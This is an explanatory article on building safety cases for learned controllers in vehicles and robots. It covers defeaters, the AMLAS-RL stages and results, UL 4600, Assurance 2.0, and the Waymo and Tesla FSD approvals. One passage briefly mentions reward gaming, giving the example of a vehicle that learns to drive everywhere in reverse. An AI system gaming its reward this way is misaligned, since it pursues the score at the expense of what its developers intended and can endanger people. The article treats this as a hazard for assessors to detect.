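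A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the case. It might contradict a claim, as when a test vehicle passes a crouching dummy at 3 m/s. It might also undermine the evidence, for example if the dummies reflect the scanner's laser better than real overalls do.

Suppose the developer of the warehouse vehicle fits a laser scanner and a simple filter that brakes in time regardless of what the learned controller proposes. A short safety case for the first hazard on the list could then look like this.

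| Narrower claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects every person in time | Trials with dummies that stand, crouch and lie down | A worker kneels behind a pallet, out of the laser's view |
| The filter keeps a long enough gap | Proof of the braking formula and a review of the program | Some workers run, but the formula assumes 1.6 m/s |
| The brakes can slow the vehicle at 2 m/s² | Brake tests with every type of load | The floor near the loading dock is oily |
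| The hardware has at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | Failure data for the scanner, relays and brakes | One power surge disables several parts at once |
| The filter has to correct the network at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without a correction | The developer has retrained the network since |

The developer has to answer each doubt or narrow the claim. For example, the company could ban running in the aisles, but it would then need evidence that people obey the ban.

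An average-cost result belongs in the last row. Suppose the cost is 1 at each step where the filter would have to correct the network. The vehicle makes 36 trips an hour, so once in 1,000 hours is once in 36,000 trips. By the union bound, an average cost of at most 1/36,000 per trip would support the claim. An average of 20 is 720,000 times too high. It could support a different claim, that the filter holds the vehicle back for only about two seconds per trip, which matters for productivity. Even a low enough average would support the last row only if the developer also showed that the simulator was realistic, and it would not support the other four rows.

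### Six stages for a controller trained by trial and error

A reviewer can mark a network's image label right or wrong, but a controller's individual actions are harder to judge because a slight left turn may be harmless or disastrous depending on what happens next.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) gave an early outline of a safety argument for controllers that keep learning while in use. The argument covers a system that is operating in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already in that state. They did not supply evidence for these claims, and they asked how a system that changes its own behaviour could keep its safety case up to date.

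York researchers later developed a more practical method called AMLAS-RL, which adapts the university's existing guidance on machine learning. Each of its six stages is meant to produce part of the safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

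1. *Scoping.* The team decides what the learned part must achieve. In the demonstration, a hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, in total, could put the goods at substantial risk. The team therefore set a limit of 20 steps. The vehicle also had to reach the goal before its energy ran out on at least 60% of missions and hit the obstacle on no more than 10%.
2. *Requirements for the learned controller.* The team translates these goals for the engineers who train it. With reinforcement learning, the requirements have to describe whole sequences of actions. The engineers also need to know which requirements conflict with the main task. Here, avoiding the zones and the obstacle could make the vehicle slower to reach its goal.
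3. *Data.* A controller that learns by trial and error has no fixed data set, because its own actions determine what it experiences. This stage therefore produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it. If training uses a simulator, the team must show that it reproduces real motion and covers the intended conditions.
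4. *Training.* The developers design the reward, train the network and test it. In the demonstration, the vehicle earned reward for approaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This was a fixed penalty, not a constraint on expected cost.
5. *Verification.* The separate team looks for situations in which the controller fails.
6. *Deployment.* The team puts the controller into the complete machine and records the sequences of events that lead to failures.

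The demonstration got as far as stage 5:

| | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 missions | Verification, 500 random missions | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

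The vehicle seemed to meet all three requirements until the second team started it 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It then failed two of them, and Imrie and colleagues advised going back to stage 3. The separate team's plan was worthwhile because it revealed a weakness that the random missions had not.

However, both teams mistakenly checked only the average number of steps in unsafe zones, when the requirement limits every mission to 20. With an average of 15.9, as many as three quarters of the missions could have exceeded that limit. The true success rate could also easily be below the required 60%, because the measured rate of 60.2% comes from 1,000 missions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%.

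The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used a program to check it against the requirements. The results were close to those of the random missions. The published formulas swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so read literally they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. This is probably a typing error in the paper, because the reported results are not swapped, but an assessor would still want to check the formulas the program used.

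The demonstration does not test two of the problems AMLAS-RL is meant to address. One is the gap between simulation and reality, since the example assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. The other is *reward gaming*, in which a controller earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. They describe how to look for such behaviour, but they did not carry out stage 6. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They also mention an earlier safety case for a learned controller on a small physical car, the Quanser QCar, whose developers applied three of the original York stages after building the controller.

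### Rules for the argument itself

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims. It lists topics and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't prescribe a design or a maximum crash rate. The list can prompt a developer to think about school buses or dirty sensors, but it can't show that the developer has handled them correctly.

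The standard also calls for monitoring *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. For the warehouse vehicle, one indicator could be how often the filter corrects the network. If the rate rises above once in 1,000 hours, the claim in the last row is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

The European Commission has tested possible indicators for cars on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Even with these scores, most alarms from such an indicator would be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

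*Assurance 2.0*, an approach developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter about the reasoning. Developers must record defeaters explicitly and say how they resolved them. They can also use probabilities to judge how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One way is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

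strength = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose the claim is that the filter corrects the network at most once in 1,000 hours. The chance of 3,000 hours without a correction is e^(−0.3), or 74%, if the true rate is a tenth of that limit, and e^(−3), or 5%, if it is just above the limit. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these chances, about 15, so the result is good evidence against a network just above the limit and stronger evidence against a worse one.

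The erratic vehicle meets the claim that at most 5% of trips contain an unsafe step, and the steady vehicle does not. Over a very long test, however, both would have an average cost of 25. The average therefore has a strength of 1, which means it provides no evidence of which vehicle meets the claim.

An assessor can also add up the probabilities that the claims are false. If each of the five claims in the warehouse case has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, by the union bound. The top claim then has at least 90% confidence, provided that the five claims are enough to establish it and no necessary claim was overlooked.

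### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo decides for itself whether to release new software. It has published the kinds of criteria it uses, including predicted collision risk and collision-avoidance test results. These are more demanding than a single average because good results in ordinary traffic do not offset a failure in a test of a particular conflict.

Waymo's cars have no human driver, so much of the safety claim depends on the networks that recognize other road users and predict what they will do. Outsiders can see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers, but they can't check a release decision without the results for that release. The August 2025 release, whose cars drove past school buses, must have passed Waymo's own review.

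### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised, a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Tesla said the system was trained on billions of kilometres of real driving. Electrek (2026) reported that the approval came under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, and was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could choose to recognize it.

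RDW examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and public roads. EVWire reports that RDW itself did more than 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs, and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment also used data from recent Tesla models without the system.

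By the rule of three, 1.8 million kilometres without a particular kind of crash would support an upper limit of one such crash per 600,000 kilometres. That is enough driving to learn about hard braking and other frequent events, but far too little to measure a death rate. A person was also ready to take over, so the driving doesn't show what the network would have done alone.

The approval does not require the network to be safe on its own. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control. One of the main claims in a safety case for this system would therefore be that the driver is watching the road, and the evidence would come from the driver-monitoring system. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a possible defeater. A member of the US Congress has asked the federal regulator whether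 Tesla's driver monitoring works.

The evidence was disputed in June. Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW rejected the accusation that Tesla had misled it. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that RDW also told Reuters it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla and bases its decisions only on its own assessment. If so, the disputed statistics do not undermine the approval, but outsiders must rely more on RDW's own work. The safety file would help them judge that work, but Tesla has asked to keep it sealed.

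The approved system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50% until RDW approved a reduction to 10% in November at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, the change lowered the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. At a braking rate of 6 m/s², this shortens the stopping distance from about 36 metres to about 20, not counting the distance travelled before the brakes act. The difference might never show up in an average crash rate, but an assessor who started with the hazard of hitting a child in a residential street would find it quickly.

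The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected to the scope of the approval, arguing in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions appear to go beyond even the planned changes to Regulation No. 171. EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### What a certificate covers

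A machinery certificate also applies only to a particular safety function. For example, a warehouse robot may navigate with a neural network and have a scanner certified to PL d. The certificate covers detecting an obstacle and stopping, but not how well the network drives. The safety claim therefore depends on the guard, as in the warehouse case above.

The safety claim in the Tesla approval depends largely on the driver. Waymo's claim depends more on its networks, but Waymo approves its own releases. No authority in these cases certified a safety function trained purely by reinforcement learning. The controller in the AMLAS-RL demonstration was trained that way, but it failed verification and was never a candidate for a certificate.

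### Approving the next version

If every retrained network needed a review as long as Tesla's first, a company with monthly releases would have 18 versions waiting before the first was approved. The Dutch proposal, presented to the UN group on AI in vehicles in October 2026, would avoid these repeated approvals by regulating AI through a company's processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the "AI Management System" would operate alongside a manufacturer's existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and cover the monitoring of vehicles in use.

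Other UN documents take a different position, although none was written as a reply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance discussed in 2023 recommended that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes, and a more recent text treats a retrained network as a new version of the system that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. The more recent text also describes regulated car systems as not learning while in use, which avoids the hardest problem in Bragg and Habli's argument.

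In April 2026 Britain proposed adding several organisational risks to the UN group's list, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. These risks include poor control of changes, safety processes that deteriorate, and a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. Each would weaken an approval that depended mainly on a company's procedures.

The school-bus failures show how hard it is to choose between auditing a company's procedures and requiring a new approval. An auditor might have found no fault with Waymo's procedures and still missed the dangerous combination of an old feature and a new prediction method. New approval tests would also have missed it unless they included a stopped school bus with another car waiting behind it.

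As a compromise, the authority could approve routine updates that pass a predefined set of hazard tests. In simulation, 300 runs of one scenario without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the new version fails that scenario less than 1% of the time. Testing 200 scenarios this way takes 60,000 runs, which is feasible for every update. The authority would keep some scenarios secret and add new ones after each incident. It would still need evidence that the simulator is realistic, and a 1% failure rate would be far too high for many hazards, so these tests could only be a first check. RDW's slides on EU exemptions for new technology include assessing the impact of software updates after approval, which is hard to do for a retrained neural network.

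### Arguing for a decision already made

A company usually writes its safety case for a product it already wants to sell, so it has strong reasons to collect favourable evidence and little reason to look for problems. The best-known warning is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious fire hazards.

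Assigning numbers to confidence does not prevent this. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims about the warehouse vehicle. The doubts add up to 25%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. If the assessor raises each figure to 99%, that minimum rises to 95% without any new testing. Assurance 2.0 is an improvement because it makes such judgements visible, but someone still has to challenge them.

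A separate team with a secret test plan is a better remedy, and the AMLAS-RL demonstration gives some evidence for it. The developers' tests looked good, but the second team's tests found a failure. Setting the requirements first also helped, because a team free to choose the pass mark afterwards could have decided that 57.6% was good enough. But both teams made the same error about averages, so a third party should also check whether each test measures what its requirement specifies.

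That third party needs to be able to resist pressure. Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described by Lambert (2026) in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*. The emails do not prove that RDW gave way, and its long test programme is some evidence that it did not. But companies will often object to the cost and length of a review, so it would be safer to set both before the review begins.

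Secrecy is harder to defend, because a list of hazards, requirements and test results would reveal much less than source code, which a company can have good reasons to protect. With such a list, ETSC or a rival engineer could have asked about the 50% speed margin before the cars were on the road.
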